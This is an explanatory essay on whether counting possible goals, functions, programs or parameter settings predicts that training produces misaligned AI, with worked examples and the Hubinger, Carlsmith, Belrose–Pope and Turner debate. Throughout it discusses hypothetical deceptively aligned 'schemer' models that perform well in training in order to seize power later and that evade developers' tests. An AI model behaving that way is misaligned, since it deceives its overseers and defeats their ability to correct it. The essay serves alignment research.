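# Parameter-space and function-space volume in arguments about which goals training finds

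## Functions, parameters and the map between them

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a system on a finite set of examples, and many different goals, including some that nobody wants, would lead it to behave well on all of them. Two open questions are which of these goals training finds and whether counting them helps to answer that.

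The counting argument is that more of the goals that fit the training data are misaligned than aligned, so training will probably produce a misaligned system unless something about it favours the aligned ones. A forum essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, sets out the same pattern for any Xs and Ys, then applies it to the goals of a superintelligent AI. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the step from "more" to "likely". Even before that step, "more" needs a unit. One can count goals, behaviours, programs or the internal settings of a network, and whether the misaligned ones outnumber the aligned ones can depend on which is counted.

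### What there is to count

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals that pass between the network's units, and the rest are biases, which the units add to the signals they receive. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all the weights and biases. Even small networks have an enormous number of settings. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses an image classifier with 75,958 parameters, each limited to two values, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings.

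A function is a complete assignment of outputs to inputs, however those outputs are computed. Two networks that give the same output on every possible input implement the same function, even if their weights are entirely different. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^n possible input combinations, and a function with a yes-or-no output assigns one of two values to each, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. That is 16 functions for two inputs and 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, for seven.

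*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network implements with it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the reasons different settings can implement the same function. Swapping two hidden units (units between input and output) together with their connections leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. A layer of 64 hidden units, like the one in the classifier above, allows up to 64! such rearrangements, or roughly 10^89. Many networks also use ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the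 output unchanged, and the same holds for any other positive factor.

That last symmetry makes plain counting impossible, because a single function then has infinitely many settings behind it. What replaces counting is a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets of possibilities, much as area assigns sizes to regions of a map. A measure whose total is one is a probability distribution. Once somebody has chosen a distribution over settings, the parameter-function map turns it into a distribution over functions:

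P(f) = the probability of the set of all θ with f_θ = f.

This quantity is the parameter-space volume of f under the chosen measure. A common choice is the initialisation distribution, from which developers draw a network's weights before training. If there are finitely many settings, one can give each the same probability, and volume is again a count.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. At each step, gradient descent works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in that direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. The search therefore takes place among parameter settings, but generalisation, which is what people care about,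 is a property of functions. A network generalises if it gives correct outputs on inputs that it did not meet in training. Pakman and colleagues note that in a large network, countless settings bring the training loss to zero, but only some of them generalise.

### A network with 27 settings

The smallest useful example is a perceptron, a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. This one has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters w1, w2 and b can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings, few enough to check by hand.

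It is easiest to sort them by b:

- With b = −1, the total rises above 0 only if both inputs are 1 and both weights are 1. Eight of the nine settings therefore give the function "always 0", and the ninth gives AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.
- With b = 0, the four settings in which neither weight is positive give "always 0" again. The other five give five different functions.
- With b = 1, the four settings in which neither weight is negative give "always 1". The other five give five further functions.

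"Always 0" has 12 settings, "always 1" has 4, and 11 other functions have one each, for 13 functions in all. Three of the 16 possible functions are missing. Two of them are XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its opposite. No choice of weights would produce either. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the perceptron is famously unable to express XOR. The third, "not both", is missing only because the grid of values is so coarse. Setting b = 1.5 and both weights to −1 would produce it.

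Suppose we train the unit on two examples, in which (0,0) and (0,1) should both give 0. Four of the 16 functions fit these examples, and the unit can express all four. They differ only on the two inputs left out of training, (1,0) and (1,1).

| Function | Output on (1,0) | Output on (1,1) | Settings | Share, counting functions | Share, counting settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1/4 | 12/15 |
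| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| x1 and not x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| Copy x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/15 |

Someone who counts functions gives "always 0" a share of one quarter, and expects the output on (1,0) to be 0 with probability 1/2. For every function that fits the examples and outputs 0 on an unseen input, another outputs 1 there and agrees with it everywhere else, so the probability stays at 1/2 however many examples the unit has got right. Learning from examples is therefore impossible if all functions are equally likely, an assumption Mingard and colleagues call a "naive null-model". Machine-learning theorists call the general result "no free lunch". Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) presents it as a basic lesson of the field that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, called inductive biases. These biases help an algorithm in some circumstances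 and make it fail in others, and a uniform count over all functions has none.

Counting parameter settings instead of functions gives a different forecast for the same unit and the same two examples. Fifteen settings fit the examples, and 12 of them (80%) implement "always 0". Thirteen of the 15 (about 87%) output 0 on (1,0).

The two forecasts differ because more settings produce some functions than others. If every function were produced by the same number of settings, the forecasts would agree, even though the map sends many settings to one function. Here, a large share of the settings produce "always 0" because there are many ways for a total to stay at or below the threshold. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the map is also uneven in much larger networks, with more settings producing simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

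The 80% also depends on the measure. The grid of three values increases the share of "always 0", because a total of exactly zero counts as an output of 0 and such ties are common on the grid. If each parameter can instead take any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely, ties have probability zero. "Always 0" and "always 1" then each fill 13/48 of the space, about 27%, compared with 44% and 15% on the grid. After the same two training examples, "always 0" has a share of 13/18, or 72%, and the output on (1,0) is 0 with probability 7/9, or 78%. The forecast changes a little but still favors 0. A more unusual distribution that nearly always drew w1 = 1 and b = 0 would reverse it. A claim about how much parameter space something fills is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies the measure.

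Strictly, 80% is the chance of ending at "always 0" if one draws settings at random until one fits, a procedure that Pakman and colleagues call Guess and Check. Gradient descent instead starts from one setting and moves through neighbouring ones. It could not even take a first step on this particular unit, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so gives no direction to follow. Volume predicts the result of training only to the extent that training reaches the fitting settings roughly in proportion to the space they fill. Valle Pérez and colleagues stated this proportionality as an explicit, informal assumption about SGD and said that it still needed much work.

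### Programs

Some arguments use a third count, over programs. Like a parameter setting, a program produces a function, and many programs produce the same one. For example, adding a line that does nothing changes a program's text but not its behaviour. There is no limit to how many such lines one can add, so every computable function has infinitely many programs, and a raw count is useless here too.

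The standard fix goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general theory of prediction based on computer programs. If we choose each bit of a computer's input by a coin toss, the chance of producing a given L-bit program is 2^−L, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The weight of an output is the sum of the weights of the programs that produce it, and short programs tend to contribute most of that sum.

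This ties the count to description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs can be written as a table of 128 bits. The function "always 0" has a very short program, such as "print 128 zeros", but a table filled in by tossing coins almost certainly has no such short program. There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so they can output fewer than one in 268 million of the 2^128 tables. Because nearly all functions are complex, weighting every function equally puts almost all of the weight on complex ones, whereas giving shorter programs more weight puts a large part of it on simple ones.

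No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the length of a table after compression. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem shows that the complexities assigned by any two universal languages (languages in which one can write any program) differ by at most a constant, whatever the object. Sterkenburg warns against relying too heavily on this bound, because the constant depends on the choice of languages, and for one particular object a suitable choice can make the difference as large as one likes. With tables as short as the four-row ones of the 27-setting unit, somebody could design a language in which XOR has the shortest program of all. More generally, he points out that description lengths and probabilities correspond to each other, so a hypothesis is simple only relative to a language,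 just as it is probable only relative to a distribution.

A weighting of programs differs from a measure on a network's parameter settings. A network has a fixed architecture and a fixed number of parameters, while programs can have any length and can run forever without producing an answer. A conclusion about programs carries over to networks only if someone shows that the network's parameter-function map favours the same functions.

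### Goals

A goal is less specific than a function or a parameter setting. Two chess players who both want to win may choose different moves in most positions, so they implement different functions but share a goal. A goal in this sense corresponds to a set of functions. The set has no sharp boundary, because people have to judge which patterns of behaviour count as pursuing the goal. Some writers instead think of a goal as a component inside the system that causes the behaviour, while Belrose and Pope hold that talk of goals is only a way of categorising behaviour. On their view, at least, the probability of a goal is the sum of the probabilities of the functions in its set, so any measure on functions or parameter settings also gives a probability for each goal.

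Although nobody would say the trained unit has goals, it can show how much the level of description matters. Three of its four fitting functions ("always 0", AND and "x1 and not x2") output 1 on at most one of the four inputs, and the fourth, "copy x1", does so on more. A person who treats these two groups as two goals and gives each an equal chance assigns the first group a probability of 1/2. Counting functions gives 3/4, and counting settings gives 14/15.

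A premise about numbers can thus be true of functions but false of parameter settings. Three of the four functions that fit the training data output something other than 0 on some input, so someone who counts functions would expect training to find one of those three. But only 3 parameter settings implement those three functions, while 12 implement "always 0".

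## Counting arguments for misaligned goals and the dispute over what they count

Writers who predict misaligned AI from the number of possible goals have rarely said whether they are counting functions, programs or parameter settings. Their critics assumed they were counting functions, and showed that such counts make badly wrong predictions about neural networks. One of the writers replied that he had always meant programs or parameter settings. Since then, the two sides have disagreed less about whether counting functions works than about whether any better count supports the same conclusion.

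### Hubinger's three classes of model

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that ordinary training will by default produce a deceptively aligned model. Such a model behaves well in training only so that it can survive and pursue its own goal later. This is narrower than dishonesty. A language model that copies a common programming bug when it could write the correct code is dishonest in Hubinger's sense, but it has no ulterior motive. Because a deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave identically in training, their performance there cannot determine which of them training finds, so Hubinger looks to the inductive biases of the training process.

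He assumes that developers have trained the model on so many difficult situations that it can only do well if it fully understands what they want. Three classes of model satisfy this assumption, and he explains them with an analogy, due to Buck Shlegeris, about people who follow the Bible perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built into it. It resembles Jesus Christ, who in Christian belief wants what God wants because he is God.
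- A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. It resembles Martin Luther, who studies the Bible in order to obey it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated goal and complies for strategic reasons. It resembles Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible to stay out of hell.

Hubinger then considers two pictures of training. In the first, path dependence is high, so the result depends on the order in which a model acquires its abilities. His argument for deception in this case compares the routes training could take and involves no counting. A half-trained model has rough stand-ins for the developers' goal, and turning these into long-term goals is a small change that immediately gives it a reason to do everything the developers reward. In the second, path dependence is low, so similar training runs converge on much the same solution, and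 the result depends on which finished model the inductive biases favour. Hubinger makes his counting argument for this second picture, which he leaned slightly towards.

Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's structure. There are several Luthers, because a model can identify the Bible in several equivalent ways, for instance by pointing to either of two identical copies. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. Hubinger concludes that specifying a Pascal probably requires fixing fewer bits than specifying either of the others.

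Hubinger also gives a more concrete version, in which a model consists of a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. All three classes of model need roughly the same world model and procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of the description their objectives need. An internally aligned model has to contain the developers' whole objective, and a corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that always leads to that objective. A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as getting gold coins. If the developers' objective becomes more complicated, the aligned models need longer descriptions and the deceptive model does not, so at some level of complexity training should favor the deceptive model. Because predicting text is such a simple objective, Hubinger guessed that language models trained only to do that would not be deceptive.

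Selecting for speed would instead favour aligned models, because a deceptively aligned model has to work out that serving the developers' objective will help its own goal, and an aligned model can skip that reasoning. Hubinger doubts that developers can exploit this, because selecting for small, fast models makes them generalise worse. He cites results from translation, where models just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data.

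The first version of the argument counts the models in each class, whereas the second compares only the simplest member of each class. Hubinger acknowledges this difference and says that, under a prior that favours simplicity, the simplest member is usually a good guide to the weight of its class. That is true if weight falls off quickly with description length, as it does for programs generated by coin tosses, but it would not be true of a plain count of functions.

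A listener asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or the literal space of parameters. Hubinger replied that the mapping between them was "pretty close" to one to one, although a network can implement the same function in several ways, and that he usually meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs. This leaves open which of the two is being counted, and the choice matters whenever far more parameter settings produce some functions than others, as in the 27-setting unit. However, Hubinger defines simplicity in the talk as the difficulty of specifying an algorithm in the weights, or the length of the code needed to write it down, and those phrases fit programs better than functions.

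### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The most detailed treatment is *Scheming AIs* (2023) by Joe Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith examines whether training will produce schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation, is somewhat better than human level, and is trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks. He bases that figure only partly on counting.

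His example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Three kinds of non-schemer would score highly: one that values gold coins collected in the episode, one that values something closely correlated with them, and one that values the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, but a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, provided that scoring highly in training is a good way to obtain them. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

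Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and gives it little weight. He does not see how to justify the last step. It would follow if SGD were equally likely to select each individual model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that may matter to training. It would also follow if we knew nothing about which individual models training favours, but training may favour a whole class at once. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob will eat when there are ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, and nobody knows which cuisine he prefers. It is tempting to give each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, roughly the same chance, which makes the chance that Bob eats Chinese food about 1/2 instead of 10/11.

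Carlsmith also warns that such counts tend to ignore how strongly the process selects among the possibilities. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to one common among creationists, who count the possible proteins or body plans, note how few would work, and conclude that evolution could not have found them. The creationist argument has the same gap, because natural selection does not pick proteins at random.

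To show how quickly selection could overcome a large count, Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals still possible, 100 additional steps would offset the imbalance, and he thinks a large training run might well contain more than a million steps. He made up the ratio and assumed the halving. Training can remove schemers only if something about them lowers their performance or makes them harder for training to reach, and the counting argument starts from the premise that they score as well as other models. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning scheming requires could be such a disadvantage, and Hubinger discusses the same disadvantage under the heading of speed.

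Carlsmith is instead moved by a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways a model could become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid them. In principle, a model could also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility significant weight merely because he could not rule it out. He considers scheming more plausible because so many different goals would lead to it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and says he would like a better way to separate its parts.

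Unlike many later participants, Carlsmith directly discusses what is being counted, though only in a footnote. He writes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure instead of a literal count. He adds that a real computer has a finite number of possible parameter settings, which one could count. He does not say which measure would make schemers the larger class, and the strict argument has no definite content until someone specifies one.

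The idea persists in much shorter forms. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, addresses why an AI would steer towards anything other than what its developers trained it to steer towards. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay quotes its answer as "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also starts from the premise that several goals are consistent with the training rewards, but it treats inductive biases as determining which of them generalises. It describes the emergence of undesirable long-horizon goals as the most uncertain of the factors that would lead to deceptive alignment. Researchers had by then seen trained systems acquire unintended goals, but the paper reported no known case in which those goals were long-horizon.

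### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope attack the form of the argument by using it to predict whether trained networks overfit, which we already know. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The parallel argument is that a network has to implement a fairly specific function to generalise, but can overfit by doing almost anything on the inputs it has not seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits. Each step corresponds to a step in Carlsmith's strict argument, but the conclusion is false, because trained networks routinely generalise.

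Before the success of deep learning, many researchers did believe something close to this. They expected any model with more parameters than data points to overfit. Belrose and Pope point to a standard 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates overfitting with polynomials. If a polynomial has enough adjustable coefficients, infinitely many curves pass through every data point, and almost all of them are useless for predicting values between the points.

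Their worked example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained in 2022 to add two numbers of up to four digits. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, which gives 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible inputs. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

Logarithms confirm the figure. The base-10 logarithm of 19,999 is about 4.3010082804, and multiplying it by 100 million gives 430,100,828.04.

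The training set contained 992 problems. A function that gets all of them right has no freedom on those 992 inputs and complete freedom on the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

The training data thus rule out all but about one function in 4 × 10^4,266, but the number of functions left has more than 430 million digits. These functions split equally among the 19,999 possible answers to any unseen problem, so a typical one gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right, or 0.005%. Roughly one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of them right, and Belrose and Pope report that their software rounded this share down to zero. Someone who took every function that fits the training data to be equally likely would be virtually certain that the network would fail on new problems, but it generalised to its test set.

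A second false prediction of counting functions is that larger networks should generalise worse than smaller ones, because they can express more functions and most of those are bad. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided that developers adjust the initialisation and step size to the width. Assuming that networks cannot represent the bad functions does not fix the count, because researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere.

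The addition example refutes a uniform count over functions, but Belrose and Pope draw a broader conclusion from it. They blame the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. They reject the principle outright, partly because it gives contradictory answers when the possibilities are divided up differently. They also deny that an AI has an underlying goal, separate from its behaviour, over which anyone could be indifferent. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting parallel alone cannot support such a low number. It shows that we can't infer that scheming is likely from the larger number of possible schemers, which removes a reason to expect schemers but gives no reason to expect none. Belrose and Pope offer other grounds, including that networks tend to learn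 functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

They extend the parallel to the hazy argument. There are also many ways to overfit while performing well in training, they write, so the same reasoning would give overfitting substantial weight, and a great deal of evidence has since shown that it should not. The parallel is weaker here because Carlsmith argues for giving schemers substantial weight only in the absence of a strong reason to think that training avoids them. Decades of experiments provided such a reason for overfitting, so it was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before those experiments and to stop afterwards. The corresponding experiments are harder to run for schemers, because a competent schemer would try to pass any test that its developers set.

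A commenter on the essay points out another difference between the two cases. Most of the functions that fit 992 addition problems give wrong answers on other problems, and a developer would notice. A capable model with almost any long-term goal would have a motive to answer new problems correctly too, because doing so is the best way to achieve its goal. On this view, a network can learn addition, medicine or programming exactly as its developers intended and still have a goal they did not intend. The commenter grants that a randomly chosen network would almost certainly be unable to deceive anyone, so counting is initially evidence against scheming. But the argument concerns powerful AI and assumes that training has already produced the ability to deceive. The commenter also accepts that if strategic deception is ruled out for other reasons, counting is negligible evidence of danger.

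### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied in a comment on the essay that Belrose and Pope had made the mistake themselves. He agreed that counting functions is never sound. In his view, such counts are not well defined in general, and where they are, they predict overfitting, which shows that they count over the wrong space. The first objection does not apply to the addition example, which has finitely many inputs and outputs, but it does apply to functions on a continuous range of inputs, where there is no obvious way to weight all functions equally. He said that a proper counting argument counts algorithms, meaning programs or parameter settings, and that his own had always done so.

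He explained the difference with an exercise. A learner has a finite set of data points that lie on a straight line, and uses a universal prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight based on the programs that produce it. The reader has to find the faulty step in the following argument:

1. The learner can either learn the line or memorise each point.
2. There is only one way to implement a line.
3. A memoriser can do whatever it likes away from the data, so there are many ways to memorise.
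4. Memorising therefore has more total weight than the line.
5. The learner will memorise.

Belrose and Pope would object to the move from "more ways" to "more weight" in step 4. Hubinger accepts that move but rejects step 2. Many different programs draw the same line, including the shortest one padded with any amount of text that has no effect, and a count of programs has to include them all.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a program occupies a tape of 1,000 bits, that the shortest instructions for the line take 100 bits, and that a memoriser needs 300 bits to store the data points and look them up. The line leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 tapes implement it. A memoriser leaves 700 bits free to specify its behaviour on new points, so all the memorisers together account for 2^700 tapes. Since every tape gets the same weight, the line has 2^200 times as much weight as all the memorising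 functions combined.

The universal prior is the same calculation on an infinite tape, with a coin toss for each bit as in Solomonoff's theory. If the computer stops reading after L bits, the rest of the tape doesn't matter, so an L-bit program has a weight of 2^−L. The computer never halts on some tapes, so the weights of the programs that do halt add up to less than one. Dividing each weight by their total gives a probability distribution. The preference for short programs follows from giving each bit an even chance.

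The same method makes the right prediction for addition. Choosing among 19,999 answers takes about 14.3 bits, so a complete table of answers to all 100 million problems takes 179 megabytes. But a program that memorises the training set has to get only 992 of those answers right, which fixes about 14,200 bits, or less than two kilobytes. It can fill the rest of the table with whatever bits come next on the tape. The 10^430,096,561 functions that fit the training data by memorising it therefore share a weight of at most about 2^−14,200. A program that adds two numbers is far shorter. If it takes 1,000 bits, it has about 2^13,200 times the weight of all the memorisers combined, so the learner should generalise.

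This also answers a second parody in Belrose and Pope's essay, that overfitting networks should be simpler than generalising ones because they can output a constant away from the training data. The constant takes little information to specify, but the network must also encode the 992 memorised answers, which takes much more.

However, a program count does not guarantee the function developers want. "Add the numbers, but answer 0 whenever the first one is 7,777" takes only a few dozen bits more than plain addition, and it fits the training data unless 7,777 comes first in one of the 992 problems. The prior gives it much less weight than plain addition, but vastly more than the memorisers. A commenter who otherwise agreed with Belrose and Pope about the overfitting parallel pointed out that the simplest generalisation need not be the intended one.

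Another commenter showed how counting programs could revive the argument for schemers. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program specifies only the shorter string and reads its goal from whatever bits come next, every continuation gives it some goal, but almost none of those goals is helpfulness. On a tape of random bits, saying that there are many possible schemers is therefore equivalent to saying that a schemer has a short specification. This assumes that the program stores its goal in a separate place and that the rest of the program pursues whatever goal is stored there, an assumption Belrose and Pope reject.

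One of Belrose's two replies to Hubinger concerned the word "indifference". Belrose argued that no probability distribution gives every infinite string of bits the same probability, so a prior that favours short programs contains a substantial assumption about what is likely. The claim about infinite strings is not quite right, because independent coin tosses define a valid distribution that gives each string probability zero and favours none. The objection does hold for finite programs, since no distribution can give infinitely many of them equal weight. The prior also depends on the choice of machine, just as description length depends on the choice of language.

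The more serious reply was that none of this concerns neural networks. Solomonoff induction, which predicts using the universal prior, requires infinite computing power, and gradient descent works by a different mechanism. Belrose saw no reason for conclusions about one to apply to the other. Hubinger answered that he had used the universal prior only to expose a mathematical error. To predict the result of training, he would use the prior closest to deep learning that is still simple enough to reason about, such as one that limits circuit size or computation. Belrose thought no one had shown that these priors were connected to neural networks either.

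Belrose added that if the aim was a realistic prior, researchers already had one in the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions that extremely wide networks implement when their weights are random. Hubinger welcomed this as exactly the kind of count he had in mind, but said it is very difficult to get from such low-level properties to a high-level one like deception. Belrose knew of no published counting argument for scheming that used this prior.

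Hubinger has the stronger argument about the mathematics of the line exercise. Counting programs avoids the absurd prediction about overfitting, so the failure of counting functions does not discredit every counting argument. Whether his talk had been about programs or parameters all along is a separate question. One participant asked how there could be "only one" aligned model if the talk concerned parameters, since a network's symmetries produce infinitely many settings with the same behaviour. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level in a talk. That is a fair account of what he meant, but although he gives a reason in the talk to think that there are many deceptive goals and that some have short descriptions, he does not estimate how many parameter settings implement a model that pursues one.

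### Turner's version of the critique

Belrose and Pope had made a different diagnosis in an earlier draft. The draft uses the same overfitting parallel and addition example as their published essay, then says that the counting arguments for overfitting and for scheming both fail because they count functions, when they should count the ways a network can implement each function. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, quoted the draft at length, lightly edited and with their permission, in an essay that appeared shortly after theirs. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) concludes that the counting argument for scheming provides practically no evidence.

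The published version instead objects to the principle of indifference in general. Turner thinks his own essay makes important points that the published one leaves out. Under the draft's objection, a defender could in principle repair the counting argument by moving it to parameter space, but the published objection rules this out because indifference over parameter settings would be as unjustified as indifference over functions. Belrose confirmed in the discussion that the objection was to indifference reasoning as such.

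According to Turner, a repaired argument would have to estimate, at least roughly, what volume of parameter space leads to scheming and what volume does not, taking the architecture's internal symmetries into account. He considers this much harder than counting functions, and suspects that anyone able to do it could also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise. He regards counting parameter settings as far more appropriate than counting functions because some evidence suggests that a function's volume in parameter space approximates the probability that SGD finds it.

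He objects more strongly to the universal prior. He considers an argument from random programs weaker than the count over functions it replaces, because neural networks do at least implement functions. That seems too strong. The count over functions is about networks, but it is wrong about them by a factor with millions of digits. A count over programs correctly predicts that a learner will generalise, though nobody has shown that networks follow the prior's preference for short programs closely enough to support the prediction about schemers.

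Turner also limits his conclusion, rejecting only the claim that larger networks will become schemers by themselves under ordinary pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) and light training on human feedback. He does not discuss systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously, and he does not argue that alignment is easy. Carlsmith's 25% estimate concerns goal-directed models trained on long tasks, so the two writers disagree less about particular systems than their conclusions suggest.

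### Where the disagreement now lies

Hubinger, Belrose and Turner all reject the inference from "most functions that fit the training data are bad" to "training will probably find a bad one". Hubinger and Turner would accept a count over a network's actual parameter space, but say that nobody understands this space well enough to do one. Belrose accepts something similar, and says the right measure is the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights. Because this distribution is a fact about the training procedure and not an expression of ignorance, Belrose does not consider a calculation based on it a counting argument.

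Belrose and Hubinger draw opposite conclusions from the missing calculation. Belrose points out that counting functions at least shows why there might be more schemers than aligned models. He treats the claim that more parameter settings implement schemers as an empirical one that could easily be false and that nobody has shown to be true. Hubinger concedes that he has no airtight argument about neural networks and that several of his assumptions could be wrong, but he considers the basic style of reasoning sound. A commenter defending him below Belrose and Pope's essay goes further, claiming that under any reasonable measure, most of the goals that fit the training data differ from what humans want.

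A critic in the same discussion asks what the counting contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. One can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, because values near 0.6 are much more probable than the rest. Counting the possible values without weighting them would suggest instead that any guess is probably wrong, since almost all of the values are wrong. A defender answers that counting still works if one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities. That is correct, but the probabilities then determine the conclusion, and they have to come from facts about networks.

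The two sides also disagree about who has to supply those facts. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, describes a general pattern of argument that predicts the larger class "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one. People who accept that default can treat ignorance about inductive biases as a reason for concern, and ask the other side to show that training favours aligned goals. Belrose and Turner do not accept the default, and without it the same ignorance supports no prediction in either direction.

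## Whether indifference has a right space to range over

A count of possibilities yields a forecast only if we assume the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal probability. Philosophers have argued about the principle for three centuries, largely over which possibilities to treat as equally probable. Writers on misaligned AI disagree over the same question.

Michael Huemer argues for the principle of indifference in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe something, a person with no reason to prefer either of two possibilities has equal reason to believe each, so the two probabilities must be equal. Belrose and Pope reply that the principle works for coins and dice only because people design them to land evenly. A falling die turns about three axes, and someone who gave every orientation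 equal probability would expect dice to come to rest balanced on a corner, which they almost never do.

### Cubes and chords

In *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how probable it is that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. Indifference over edge lengths gives 1/2. Face areas range from 0 to 4 square centimetres, and a cube with an edge below 1 cm has faces below 1 square centimetre, so indifference over areas gives 1/4. Volumes range from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, so indifference over volumes gives 1/8.

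The three calculations describe the same cubes. A uniform distribution over edge lengths puts half of the cubes into the smallest eighth of the range of volumes, so someone who chooses it to express ignorance is making a strong assumption about volumes. The same can happen in a network. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 2, and one engineer stores the weight itself while another stores its cube and takes the cube root before using it. Their networks can do exactly the same things, but with a uniform distribution over the stored number, the probability that the weight is below 1 is 1/2 in the first network and 1/8 in the second.

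In an older puzzle, from 1889, Joseph Bertrand considered an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. He asked how likely a randomly drawn chord (a straight line across the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer only if the other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is 1/3 of the circumference.
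- Choose the distance of the chord from the centre. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle. It now has to fall inside a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each answer is right for some way of drawing chords. Bertrand concluded that none of them was false, none was exact, and the question was badly posed. "A random model that does well in training" likewise has no definite meaning until someone describes the procedure that picks the model.

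### Rejecting the principle

Van Fraassen thinks that anyone who calls such problems badly posed has already given up the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to supply probabilities when information was missing, and it would be unnecessary if the problem stated which quantity to treat as uniform.

He also discusses its best-known success, which predicts how often a needle dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart will cross a line. If every angle and every distance from the nearest line is equally likely, the probability is 1/π, or about 0.318, and experiments agree. But one can also describe the needle's orientation by how far it reaches at right angles to the lines. Treating that reach as uniform, instead of the angle, gives 1/4. On van Fraassen's view, the successful prediction depended on a fact about how needles fall, and no logical rule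 guarantees such facts.

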